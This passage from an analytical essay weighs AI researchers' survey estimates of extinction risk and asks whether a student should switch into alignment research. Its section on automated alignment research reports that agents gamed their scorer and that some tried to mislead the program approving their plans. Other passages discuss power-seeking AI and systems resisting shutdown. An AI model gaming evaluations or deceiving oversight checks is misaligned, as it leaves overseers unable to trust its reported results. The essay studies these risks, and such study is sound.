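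The table shows that both groups expected powerful AI and thought it could do harm. They gave similar forecasts for severe harm within the next thousand years, which included large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for even an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

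These views rested on more general beliefs. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group reasoned from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived, and expected people to fare badly once something more intelligent existed. They also put more trust in arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought a poor way to predict the future.

Readers disagreed about how to interpret that last difference. One suspected that the concerned group might trust long arguments only when the subject was AI, which would be special pleading. Another thought the group had to rely on long arguments because anyone who predicts a break with history must explain how it would happen, while a sceptic can point out that nothing like it has ever happened. A third replied that complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them,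 and added that specialists who devote their careers to preventing extinction have more to lose by changing their minds than superforecasters do.

Only 22 people took part, and the institute had chosen them because they disagreed strongly, so the result can't show how most AI researchers would react to the same eight weeks. People with less fixed opinions might change their views more. Both groups also thought that a change of mind among their own peers would be strong evidence, which suggests that their beliefs came partly from those peers.

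Most of the project's shorter-term questions will be settled in 2030. It would be worth asking the same 22 people again before then, since the attack on Hugging Face may be the kind of demonstration that would change the sceptics' minds.

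## Deciding how much weight expert opinion deserves

People who quote ESPAI usually hope that what AI researchers think will change what their listeners think. This would be deference, which means adopting an opinion, or moving towards it, because experts hold it rather than because of their arguments. The case for it is short:

1. AI researchers know more about AI than other people do.
2. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends on facts about AI.
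3. Therefore, their opinion of the risk should move ours.

Both premises are roughly true, but they support a weaker conclusion than most people draw from them.

### What AI researchers know

AI researchers know more about neural networks than lawyers do, but they may be no better at judging an uncertain future. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or even than chance. He adds that experts are vulnerable to much the same biases. This seems too sweeping as a general rule, since weather forecasters do well, but they find out every day whether they were right, and nobody gets that kind of practice at forecasting extinction.

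The second premise leaves out everything that isn't a fact about AI. Suppose a researcher sees an 80% chance that companies will build dangerously capable systems, a 25% chance that those systems will then pursue harmful goals, and a 50% chance that nobody will stop them in time. Multiplying the three gives a 10% risk. Her work helps her estimate the first two numbers, but the third depends on companies, governments and armies. If the third should have been 10%, the risk is 2%, and knowing more about AI wouldn't have helped her notice the error.

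The conclusion also assumes that researchers share an opinion. Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, agrees that people can generally trust an expert consensus, but he doesn't find one among AI researchers. In ESPAI 2024, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. One of his readers replied that policy should be very similar whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 17%, because in both cases people should try to make it far smaller. So researchers can disagree widely about the probability and still mostly agree that the danger deserves attention.

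### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. The table applies these to three groups whose estimates people often quote.

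| | Machine-learning authors | Alignment specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | ESPAI mostly collects numbers, not reasons | Long published arguments that critics can answer | Written reasons in XPT |
| Agreement | Very wide spread | Most see a serious risk, but many have read the same few writers | Mostly low estimates |
| Credentials | Reviewed papers on machine learning, rarely on risk | No standard qualification | Accurate short-range forecasts |
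| Interests | Careers depend on progress in AI | Jobs and grants depend on concern about risk | Little at stake directly |
| Track record | Mixed | No group score in the surveys named here | Good in general, poor on recent AI progress |

No group comes out ahead on every row, and the rows don't deserve equal weight.

Goldman doubts that novices can judge expert arguments directly, because they can't check most of the premises. They can still watch a debate, and if one side answers every objection and the other never does, that is some evidence that the first side knows more, although a practised speaker can give that impression without knowing more. This doesn't help much with AI risk, where both sides have had answers ready for years. But Goldman is writing about people who must decide before they can become experts. A doctoral student in machine learning can check many of the technical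 premises, and a few months of reading would let her follow most of the others.

Goldman distinguishes a field's main questions from questions about the evidence and how other researchers have judged it. In AI risk, the main question is whether a catastrophe will happen. Alignment specialists probably know the existing arguments and replies better than anyone else, which makes them experts in a weak sense that Goldman allows, even if their answer to the main question is wrong. Most machine-learning authors haven't studied these arguments closely, so a NeurIPS paper is a credential in a neighbouring subject, not in AI risk.

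Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. In his example, only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can check. After several such successes, a novice has good reason to trust the astronomer's next prediction, but nobody can build up a record like this on human extinction.

A track record on other events may not help either. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it. The other does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case he reports 1%, even for a one-in-a-million risk. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably, with a common scoring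 rule, that the first forecaster is better. We therefore can't tell from a superforecaster's excellent scores on elections whether she exaggerates tiny risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that if anyone's estimates of AI risk deserve weight, those of forecasting experts do, because such people have outperformed specialists in the past. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier explanation of why skill at ordinary forecasts may not carry over to predicting extinction.

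### How beliefs sort people into fields

People who worry about AI are the most likely to take up alignment work, so alignment specialists would on average give high estimates of the danger even if it were small. Once they join the field, they mostly talk to people who agree with them. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that giving a high estimate has become a way to show commitment in this community, and they recommend giving its views on AI safety no deference.

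Capabilities researchers, who try to make AI more powerful, are self-selected in the other direction, toward less worry. People can leave if they come to believe that their work endangers everybody, and those who stay have careers, and sometimes company shares, that are easier to enjoy if they think the danger is small. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk, SMARTmania reports. If many of his colleagues feel the same way, the worried people who stay at the laboratories will mainly be in jobs they think make AI safer.

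Financial interests can also push estimates up, since a company may gain from talk of danger that makes its product sound powerful. When marketing came up in the same series of interviews, Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that people who believe this can easily imagine the change being for the worse. Nobody has measured which of these effects is larger.

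These pressures are worth taking seriously. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the papers sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But a motive for holding a belief doesn't make the belief false. Many cardiologists chose their speciality because they thought heart disease was a serious problem, and they were right. Similarly, the difference between 38% and 5% doesn't prove that the other 95% of company-sponsored papers were wrong about their drugs, but it does mean that a reader should trust them less.

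To see how large the discount should be, suppose 100 people study the arguments about AI risk. Twenty conclude that the risk is 25% and go into alignment, while eighty conclude that it is 1% and do something else. A survey of the alignment specialists would give 25%, and a survey of everyone else would give 1%. The student should want the average over all 100, which is 5.8%, because it doesn't depend on what work people chose afterwards. She can't look it up, but organisers of courses on AI risk could get close by surveying everyone who enrols, including those who lose interest and drop out, at the end of the course and before they choose jobs.

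Until someone does that, the student can ask what each group would say if the risk were low. Alignment specialists would probably still give high estimates, so their median should hardly change her view. She can learn more from people who change their minds against their own interests, such as a capabilities researcher who gives up a good salary after seeing how a model behaves, or an alignment specialist who decides the problem is easier than they thought and says so. Even then, she should ask whether new evidence or a new circle of friends changed their minds.

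### Why 1,580 answers can count as ten

ESPAI's large sample makes deferring to its results look safer than it is. If 1,580 people measured a table with the same misprinted ruler, averaging their measurements would not remove the ruler's error. AI researchers read many of the same papers and follow the same news, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

Goldman shows with Bayes' rule, which says how far new evidence should shift a belief, why agreement can be worthless. What counts is how much more likely an expert is to hold an opinion *H* if it is true than if it is false:

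*P*(expert believes *H* | *H* is true) / *P*(expert believes *H* | *H* is false).

Suppose the student gives *H* a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and then learns that an expert believes it. If the expert is twice as likely to believe *H* when it is true as when it is false, the student's odds double to 2 to 4, or 33%. A second expert who is equally reliable and reached the same opinion independently would double them again, to 4 to 4, or 50%. But if the second expert believes whatever the first one does, he would have agreed whether or not *H* was true, so the student should stay at 33%.

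The second expert may add nothing even if he sometimes disagrees with the first. If he agrees 80% of the time, and is as likely to agree when the first is wrong as when the first is right, his opinion adds no evidence about whether the first is right. It adds evidence only if he would have caught some of the first expert's mistakes, perhaps by running his own experiment or by looking hard for flaws in the first expert's reasons. Scientists often check each other's results in these ways, but most ESPAI respondents probably haven't checked each other's views on extinction like this.

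Real opinions usually lie somewhere between full independence and copying. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that a set of dependent sources gives only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, *n* people are equally accurate and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*. Their effective number is then

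*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For 1,580 respondents and a correlation of 0.1, this is 1,580 / 158.9, or about 10.

| Respondents | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,580 | 1,580 | 94 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| No limit | No limit | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how far the average tends to be from the true value. Suppose each forecast of the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) contains an error shared by the whole field, typically 10 years, and a personal error, typically 30 years. The shared error makes up 10² / (10² + 30²) of the total variance, so *r* is 0.1. Averaging 1,580 forecasts nearly cancels out the personal errors, but the average will still typically be off by about 10 years. The average forecast of ten people who were each as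 inaccurate as these respondents, but had no shared error, would be about as accurate.

The answers in ESPAI vary widely, but they could still share a large error, because a mistake that raises every answer by the same amount doesn't change the spread. One possible source of shared error is the questionnaire. AI Impacts gives respondents different versions of the extinction question, but every version asks for a percentage, which may push very small estimates up.

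The 0.1 is only an illustration. Nobody can measure the correlation for extinction without knowing the true risk. Researchers could estimate the correlation for forecasts that have already come due, and it probably isn't close to zero, since most groups have recently underestimated AI. The formula also applies only when the answers are used as evidence about the world. As evidence of what AI researchers believe, all 1,580 answers still count in full, apart from the problem of who chose to reply.

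### Should the student split the difference?

Philosophers have long argued about how to respond when someone equally competent disagrees with you. *Epistemic modesty* (2017) starts with the simplest case, in which the other person is exactly as intelligent, rational and well informed as you are and shares your basic assumptions. Suppose the student puts the risk at 2% and such a person puts it at 20%. A bystander who knew only that they were equally good judges would have no reason to favour either estimate, and might settle on 11%. The student seems to have no better reason to favour 2%, since the fact that an opinion is hers isn't evidence for it.

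Lewis (2017) goes much further in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, arguing that in most cases people should follow the consensus of experts rather than their own view of the arguments. In his day trading example, an amateur who is certain that a share is about to crash should remember that professionals with better information are trading the same share. On this view, the student's opinion of AI risk counts as just one among thousands.

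Deciding how much to rely on experts is much harder for AI risk than for shares. Readers first have to decide who the experts are, and that choice largely determines the answer, because the median risk estimate is 10% among ESPAI respondents, 25% among the safety leaders and below 1% among superforecasters. Choosing between these groups requires opinions about AI risk and about what makes someone a good judge of it, so readers can't avoid relying on their own judgement. Someone who has spent a year on the arguments may also know more about this question than a respondent who has published fifty papers but had hardly thought about the arguments before opening the questionnaire.

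Some philosophers object to modesty in principle. According to Daoust's *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, many of them think that people must regard their own standards for forming beliefs as among the most reliable available to them, and that doing otherwise involves a problematic incoherence or self-distrust. Daoust partly disagrees, arguing that modesty is permissible in some social settings where people with limited abilities work together, such as juries. A research field is a little like a jury, because no member can check everything and each has to rely on the others.

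But a jury whose members all defer to each other is no better than a single juror. If every researcher moved to the median view before answering a survey, their answers would agree but contain almost no independent information. Lewis has a good solution. He separates a person's "credence by my lights", based on her own reading of the evidence, from her credence all things considered, which also takes other people's views into account. The first is usually more helpful to report publicly, and the second is the one to act on.

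In ESPAI's extinction questions, AI Impacts doesn't ask respondents whether they are giving their own estimate or one adjusted for their colleagues' views. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% but knows the results of earlier rounds might enter 5% out of respect for his colleagues. Averaging his answer with theirs would count their opinions twice. AI Impacts could fix this by asking for both numbers, and the difference would show how much researchers defer to each other.

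### What a survey can refute

Katja Grace's defence of the surveys doesn't require readers to defer to AI researchers. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she uses the surveys to refute the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried. Without that belief, people need some other reason to feel safe, and the concern deserves serious investigation.

This argument holds despite nearly all the problems with the percentages. In ESPAI 2024, about 760 people put the risk at 10% or more. Even if nobody who ignored the invitation was worried, and the true risk is far below 10%, several hundred researchers would still be worried. The argument requires only that respondents meant what they wrote, even if most did no careful risk analysis, as Thomas Dietterich suspects.

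Refuting the claim that "no serious researcher is worried" removes a reason for confidence, but it doesn't show that the worried researchers are right. The refutation is also less needed in 2026, because the heads of several AI companies have publicly said that they are worried. The survey also shows that the concern extends to hundreds of researchers who have never signed a famous letter or appeared on television.

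Some critics think even this much attention does harm. Tim van Erven told Scientific American that vague ideas about extinction are a smokescreen that distracts from more urgent problems. Grace replied that the different concerns together make a stronger case for being careful. They can if the same measures help with several problems, as outside testing of models might. But van Erven has a point when two problems compete for the same researchers.

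### Can a guess guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some experts are worried, but reject using those experts' probability estimates in public policy. They describe three ways to justify a probability. Insurers use past cases, such as accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining counts of thousands of smaller impacts with a physical model. There are no comparable past cases and no such model for extinction from AI, which leaves only personal judgement, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation they could accept, and that a survey median is not such an explanation. They conclude that policymakers should ignore surveys that merely add up researchers' guesses.

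Grace answers that every policy relies on guesses. A government that chooses between rushing a technology and regulating it is guessing at the benefits and harms either way. She thinks that where no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever has to decide.

She is right that governments can't avoid guessing, and Narayanan and Kapoor guess too. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast with no model behind it. They recommend policies that suit a range of risk levels and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One of their readers asked whether such policies should also do good if the risk is high. A government that picks measures only because they are harmless if the risk is 0.01% is betting that the risk is not as high as 10%.

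They have a strong point about explanation, because a 10% estimate without reasons can't persuade anyone who doubts it. Surveys would be more useful to governments if they collected respondents' reasons along with their numbers. Andrew Lohn's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, takes a position between the two. Lohn accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but points out that policymakers can ask experts for things other than a probability.

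The student's position also differs from a government's. Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasts may help private decision-makers, and she is one. Changing her research topic won't restrict anybody's freedom, so she can act on a guess that she couldn't defend to every reasonable sceptic. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the ways in which experts might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. She isn't proposing restrictions, so she has to consider errors in both directions.

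### A procedure

1. **Write down an estimate before looking at anyone else's.** The student should split it into parts, such as whether companies will build dangerously capable systems, whether those systems will pursue harmful goals and whether anyone will stop them. This is her credence by her own lights, and she should keep a record of it.
2. **Take facts from the people who work with them.** Machine-learning researchers can tell her what current systems do and which methods fail. Alignment specialists can tell her which arguments and replies already exist. Forecasters can tell her how often governments and companies have reacted to a danger in time.
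3. **Work through the arguments herself.** She should check whether Stuart Russell's reasoning about badly specified goals applies to the systems she trains, and look for the best reply to it. If she finds a flaw that seems decisive, she should show it to someone who disagrees, because specialists may have answered it years ago.
4. **Treat each group as a few voices.** She shouldn't give machine-learning authors a hundred times the weight of another group because a hundred times as many of them answered. She should discount a group further if its members would have said the same thing whatever the risk was.
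5. **Ask what the experts assumed about prevention.** Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that the chance of a large asteroid hitting Earth could be close to zero because people would deflect it. It would be a mistake to conclude that nobody needs to prepare. A researcher's low estimate of AI risk may likewise assume that other people will solve the alignment problem.
6. **Combine the estimates in several ways.** Suppose she arrives at 3%, and three groups give 10%, 25% and 1% for the same outcome. With equal weights, the average is about 10%. If she gives half the weight to the lowest group and divides the rest equally, it is about 7%, and if she gives half to the highest, it is about 15%. If she would make the same choice at 7% and at 15%, she can stop arguing about whom to trust.

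## From expert opinion to a decision about who should work on alignment

Suppose the student has weighed the experts' estimates and settled on a 10% risk of catastrophe from AI. To get from there to changing her research topic, she needs an argument with four premises:

1. The risk is substantial.
2. Research can reduce it.
3. Too few people do that research.
4. She would achieve more there than in the work she would otherwise do.

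ESPAI's 51% figure is evidence only that the risk is substantial. The surveys support that claim, at least enough to show that many people in the field believe it.

The surveys provide less evidence about whether research can reduce the risk. In 2023, 30% of ESPAI's respondents rated work on Stuart Russell's problem as less valuable today than work on other AI problems. Anyone who thought such work was useless would presumably be among them, so most respondents seem to think it can achieve something. The 70% who wanted society to give safety research more priority probably thought that too few people were doing it.

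The surveys provide almost no evidence on whether this student would contribute more in alignment than elsewhere. AI Impacts asks what society should do, and no respondent knows her skills or other options.

If she were 80% sure of each premise, and her doubts about them were unrelated, she should be only 41% sure that all four hold. She can change topic without being certain, but she needs some idea of how much she could expect to achieve.

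### How 80,000 Hours makes the case

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, has called AI risk the world's most pressing problem since 2016. AI Impacts published its first ESPAI results in 2017, so those results can't have been the original reason for this view.

The 2022 article by 80,000 Hours on the subject presented surveys of machine-learning experts and recent advances in AI as background. Qureshi (2025), in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*, explains that a new article has replaced the 2022 one and focuses on power-seeking AI systems, which the old article had treated as the main concern among several.

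80,000 Hours' new article, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, mentions the 2023 open statement on extinction near the beginning, then argues for five claims. The first four are steps towards a catastrophe: people will probably build advanced systems with long-term goals, such systems may try to gain power, they could succeed, and developers might build them without enough protection despite knowing the danger. The fifth is that work on the problem is "tractable and neglected", which combines two premises, that research can help and that too few people do it.

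This is a sensible way to use expert opinion. The statement shows that the worry is respectable, and the rest of the case has to come from the arguments. But an article for thousands of readers can't determine whether a particular reader is suited to the work.

### The number that surveys don't ask for

The expected benefit of one more researcher is the risk multiplied by the fraction of it that this researcher removes:

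benefit = *r* × *f*.

If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, multiplying the benefit by eight billion gives the number of lives she can expect to save over her career. The table uses three values of *r*: the superforecasters' 0.38%, the 10% the student settled on, and the AI safety leaders' 25%.

| Fraction of the risk removed (*f*) | Risk of 0.38% | Risk of 10% | Risk of 25% |
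|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,040 lives | 80,000 lives | 200,000 lives |
| 1 in 1 million | 30 lives | 800 lives | 2,000 lives |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.3 lives | 8 lives | 20 lives |

The benefit grows 66-fold from left to right and 10,000-fold from bottom to top. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' low risk estimate but thinks a researcher removes one part in 10,000 of the risk expects to save 3,040 lives. That is more than the 2,000 expected by someone who accepts the safety leaders' estimate but thinks a researcher removes one part in a million.

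Even the 66-fold range exaggerates the disagreement about AI. Unlike the superforecasters' question, the safety leaders' question covered any cause, not just AI, and included permanent disempowerment. People could survive disempowerment, so the right-hand column also overstates the lives at stake.

The values of *f* are guesses based on how much a whole field of researchers might reduce the risk. If 1,000 researchers would together cut the risk by a tenth over their careers, each would remove one part in 10,000 of the risk on average. If it took 10,000 researchers to cut it by a hundredth, each would remove one part in a million. The lowest value describes a field that mostly works on the wrong problems, or whose results companies ignore. A researcher could also have no effect on the risk, or increase it.

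The student can also work out how large *f* must be for alignment to be the better choice. Suppose she could expect to save 50 lives by staying in her current field, medical imaging. At a risk of 25%, she would have to remove more than one part in 40 million of the danger by working on alignment. At 0.38%, she would have to remove more than one part in about 600,000. So the risk estimate affects her decision, but only if she knows *f* well enough to tell whether it is above or below the threshold.

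An expert's reasons for choosing one number also tend to affect the other. People who put the risk very high often do so because they think alignment is extremely difficult, in which case one more researcher would remove a smaller fraction of the risk. Others put the risk low because they expect somebody to solve the problem anyway, which also leaves her less to do. She therefore can't safely take the risk from one expert and *f* from another.

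None of the surveys described so far includes a question about *f*. AI Impacts could ask respondents how much the risk would fall if twice as many people worked on alignment. Their responses would still be guesses, but readers could see how much the answers differed.

They would probably differ widely even among specialists. *Big Picture AI Safety*, based on interviews with people in the field, found more opposition than expected to standard views, such as the view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. If specialists disagree about what the field should be doing, some of them are probably working on projects that reduce risk very little. The student's choice of project may therefore matter as much as the choice of field.

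### How many people already work on safety

For years, people who called the field neglected often said that about 300 people worked in it, a figure 80,000 Hours used in 2022. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* arrived at the same number for technical research. A commenter on it could find only one source for 80,000 Hours' figure, a database called AI Watch.

The most recent detailed count, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (September 2025), estimates that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, counting part-time staff as fractions of a full-time person. The author used an AI search tool to find organisations and estimated from their websites how many staff worked on safety. The technical list has 70 entries, 68 of them still active, with 620 people. According to a curve fitted to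 the data, the technical workforce has grown by 21% a year. At that rate, it would have reached about 750 by September 2026.

The count includes people who work on interpretability, security and testing for dangerous abilities, so fewer people work on alignment in the narrow sense. The list also contains mistakes, such as listing Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

Omissions are probably a bigger problem. One commenter, who works on technical safety at a university, objected that the analysis in effect counts people at organisations known for AI safety, so it misses academics who do the same research under another name and many people at Chinese institutes. The author agreed that the analysis wouldn't count someone who calls herself a language-model researcher but spends half her time on alignment.

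The figures for the big companies also look low. The list gives Anthropic 40 people, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, a total of 85. Olson (2026) made her own rough estimate for Bloomberg in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. According to Mentat's summary of her column, *Safety's rounding error*, she estimated about 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Replacing the 85 with Olson's figure would raise the technical total to about 900, although companies define safety work differently and her count may include people who do no research.

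For the student, the difference between 600 and 900 matters less than it seems. She needs the marginal value of a researcher, which is what the next person adds, and not the average value of those already there. To see how the two can differ, suppose that *n* researchers together remove a fraction of the risk equal to

*R*(*n*) = 0.02 × ln(1 + *n*),

a curve that rises quickly at first and then flattens, as it would if the earliest researchers took the most promising problems. With 600 researchers, the field removes 12.8% of the risk, an average of one part in 4,700 each. The next person removes only about one part in 30,000. With 900 researchers already at work, the next person would remove about one part in 45,000. Counting the field wrongly by half would therefore change her expected benefit by a factor of 1.5, which is tiny beside the range in the table.

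Real research may not follow such a curve. A newcomer could start a line of work that occupies fifty others, or an organisation that hires them. She could also take a job that would otherwise have gone to somebody almost as good. Then she adds only the difference between them, plus whatever the other candidate does instead. An extra person is more likely to be useful in a small field, but not certain to be.

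### Alignment research by AI systems

By August 2026, people seeking alignment jobs were competing partly with AI. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and told them to fix ten faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and obeying disguised harmful requests.

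Five agents worked on each fault at the same time. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, wrote it up, trained the model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It then started again, for up to 48 hours. The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

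If training raises a model's honesty score from 60% to 80%, for example, it closes half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five tests. The mean is zero if even one test shows no improvement. Chen and colleagues banned copying answers from a stronger model, and rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

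For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

They then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents working for that long cost about $130, at roughly $4 an hour each, not counting the computers that trained the models. The people received $150 an hour, so one idea could cost up to $1,200.

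The comparison favored the agents. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. In a separate experiment, which is harder to dismiss, they started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The human ideas made no difference to how well the agents did.

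In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a behavioural test covering the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Anthropic has an interest in such a result, and two of the three researchers are affiliated with it, so it would be useful for outsiders to repeat the trial.

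All of this work addressed faults that people had already identified and knew how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research instead involve vague tasks whose results are hard to judge. Automated research could then contain systematic errors that neither humans nor AI agents notice, even if the agents weren't trying to sabotage anything. Developers would believe that their next system was safe when it wasn't, which is worse than knowing that they had failed.

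Chen and colleagues' agents sometimes cheated. A review of 1,601 attempts found 39 cases, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance. A few tried to mislead the program that approved their plans. The review caught these, but a more capable agent might hide its cheating better.

For the student, the range of *f* now depends heavily on the kind of alignment work she chooses. If she spends her doctorate finding better training methods for known faults, she may be competing with software that costs $4 an hour. She could add much more by discovering a fault that nobody has measured and building a good test for it, because hundreds of agents could then work on fixing it. Checking whether automated research is sound should also become more valuable as the amount of that research grows.

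The ESPAI respondents had none of these results in mind when they judged the value of alignment work. A researcher who thought in late 2024 that the field urgently needed more people might now say it needs more computing power or different people.

### Objections to moving people into alignment

Many researchers think the harms AI does today deserve the effort more than future catastrophes do. Only 3% of respondents in the London survey named existential risk as their biggest worry. The two kinds of work sometimes overlap, since the ten faults in Chen and colleagues' study include social bias, leaking private information and making things up. But a talented researcher who spends five years studying whether future systems will seek power can't spend those years on biased hiring software. If she knows a lot about hiring and has no good idea for preventing power-seeking, present harms deserve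 her effort more, even if the risk of catastrophe is 10%.

A more awkward objection is that safety research can make AI more dangerous by speeding up its development. A model that reliably does what its users want is safer but also easier to sell, and the extra income pays for a more powerful one. Suppose a method directly removes two millionths of the risk but adds three millionths by making dangerous systems arrive sooner. The researcher's *f* is then minus one millionth, so a higher risk estimate makes her work look more harmful.

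How serious this is depends on the project. A company whose model fails a test for deception has a reason to delay the product, and a cheap fix removes that reason. Companies are also most likely to adopt methods that leave a model's abilities intact, a condition Chen and colleagues set. The student can ask whether a company that cared only about profit would pay for the project. If so, the company will probably do the work without her, and she should be more wary of the side effects.

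Others think that governance is the bottleneck, and the safety leaders' ranking of fields supports them. The headcounts seem to be evidence against this, since nearly as many people do non-technical work as technical research. But the count includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and a commenter from that research centre thought that only about a quarter of its work concerned the governance of transformative AI. If other broad institutes are similar, fewer people work on governance than the count suggests.

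That is a good reason for someone equally suited to alignment research and governance to choose governance, but a weaker one for a machine-learning student who enjoys experiments and dislikes meetings. The greater need in governance would make up for the difference in ability only if she were nearly as good at policy as at research.

Finally, some people distrust the calculation because a small chance of a vast harm can justify almost anything. They have a point if the calculation includes future generations. With a quadrillion future people, a risk of 0.38% and an *f* of one in 100 million, the expected benefit is 38,000 lives. Nobody could tell an *f* of one in 100 million from zero, so any activity with an imaginable connection to extinction would have a higher expected benefit than most work in medicine.

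The table avoids this by counting only people alive today. At the same risk and the same *f*, the benefit is 0.3 lives, and the student should stay in medical imaging. The argument for alignment can therefore fail, as a reasonable argument should be able to. Anyone who wants to count future generations should also count them for pandemic prevention and nuclear disarmament. They should still explain how the work would reduce the risk, because multiplying by a larger population doesn't provide evidence for a made-up *f*.

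### What 97 researchers said about changing their work

Whether more people move into alignment also depends on what would persuade them. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Of these, 92 had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and Gates chose the other five on recommendation. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* explains that Gates recruited the interviewees by cold email and paid them. The emails didn't mention AI safety, but few people replied, and Gates thinks this biased the sample towards friendly people.

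Gates asked people whether two arguments were valid. The first was that highly intelligent systems won't do exactly what their designers intended, and that this would be dangerous. At some point in the conversation, 55 people accepted this argument and 58 rejected it, so at least 18 did both. People were also divided on the second argument, that such systems would have a reason to stop people from switching them off.

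Those who disagreed often expected developers to solve the problem as part of their normal work, or expected testing to catch it before release. Some replied that humans have alignment problems too. These are mostly claims about how companies and engineers will behave, so a better mathematical argument wouldn't answer them.

Of the 55 people who discussed whether they would work on alignment, 13 (24%) were potentially interested. Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments, and counting everyone who didn't discuss the question as uninterested lowers the share to 13%. Almost all of the 13 wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific research question or some incentive. The uninterested had other priorities, wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems, or felt they weren't close enough to the front of the field. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*,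 Gates concludes that researchers are looking for concrete problems close to their existing skills, which they could add to their work without starting again.

Five to six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15%, or about twelve people, said it had led them to do something new at work. Oddly, none of these people had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview.

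This suggests that stated interest is a poor guide to what people do, although twelve is a small number and a "new action" could be as minor as reading a paper. There was also no comparison group, and people reported the effect to the person who had interviewed them, so some may have exaggerated it to be polite.

Gates also looked for traits that predict sympathy for the arguments. Researchers who expected advanced AI sooner were more interested in alignment, and those at higher-ranked universities were more sympathetic to the arguments. People in reinforcement learning, who train systems with rewards, seemed more receptive than those in computer vision. But Gates tested dozens of combinations without correcting for the number of tests, and warns that the results by research area shouldn't be trusted.

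In a pilot study with Collin Burns, Gates asked 28 randomly selected conference authors to rate introductory readings on AI safety. The respondents preferred technical pieces by machine-learning researchers and disliked philosophical ones, especially those that emphasised existential risk or fear. A series by Jacob Steinhardt on how AI systems change as they grow came first, and a talk by Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI came last. Gates's own talk came second, which is a potential conflict of interest.

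The researchers rated how much they liked and agreed with each text, and how informative it was. A commenter pointed out that none of these ratings shows whether a text persuades anyone to take AI risk seriously. Steinhardt's series covers the risk only briefly, so readers could enjoy it and agree with it without taking the risk more seriously.

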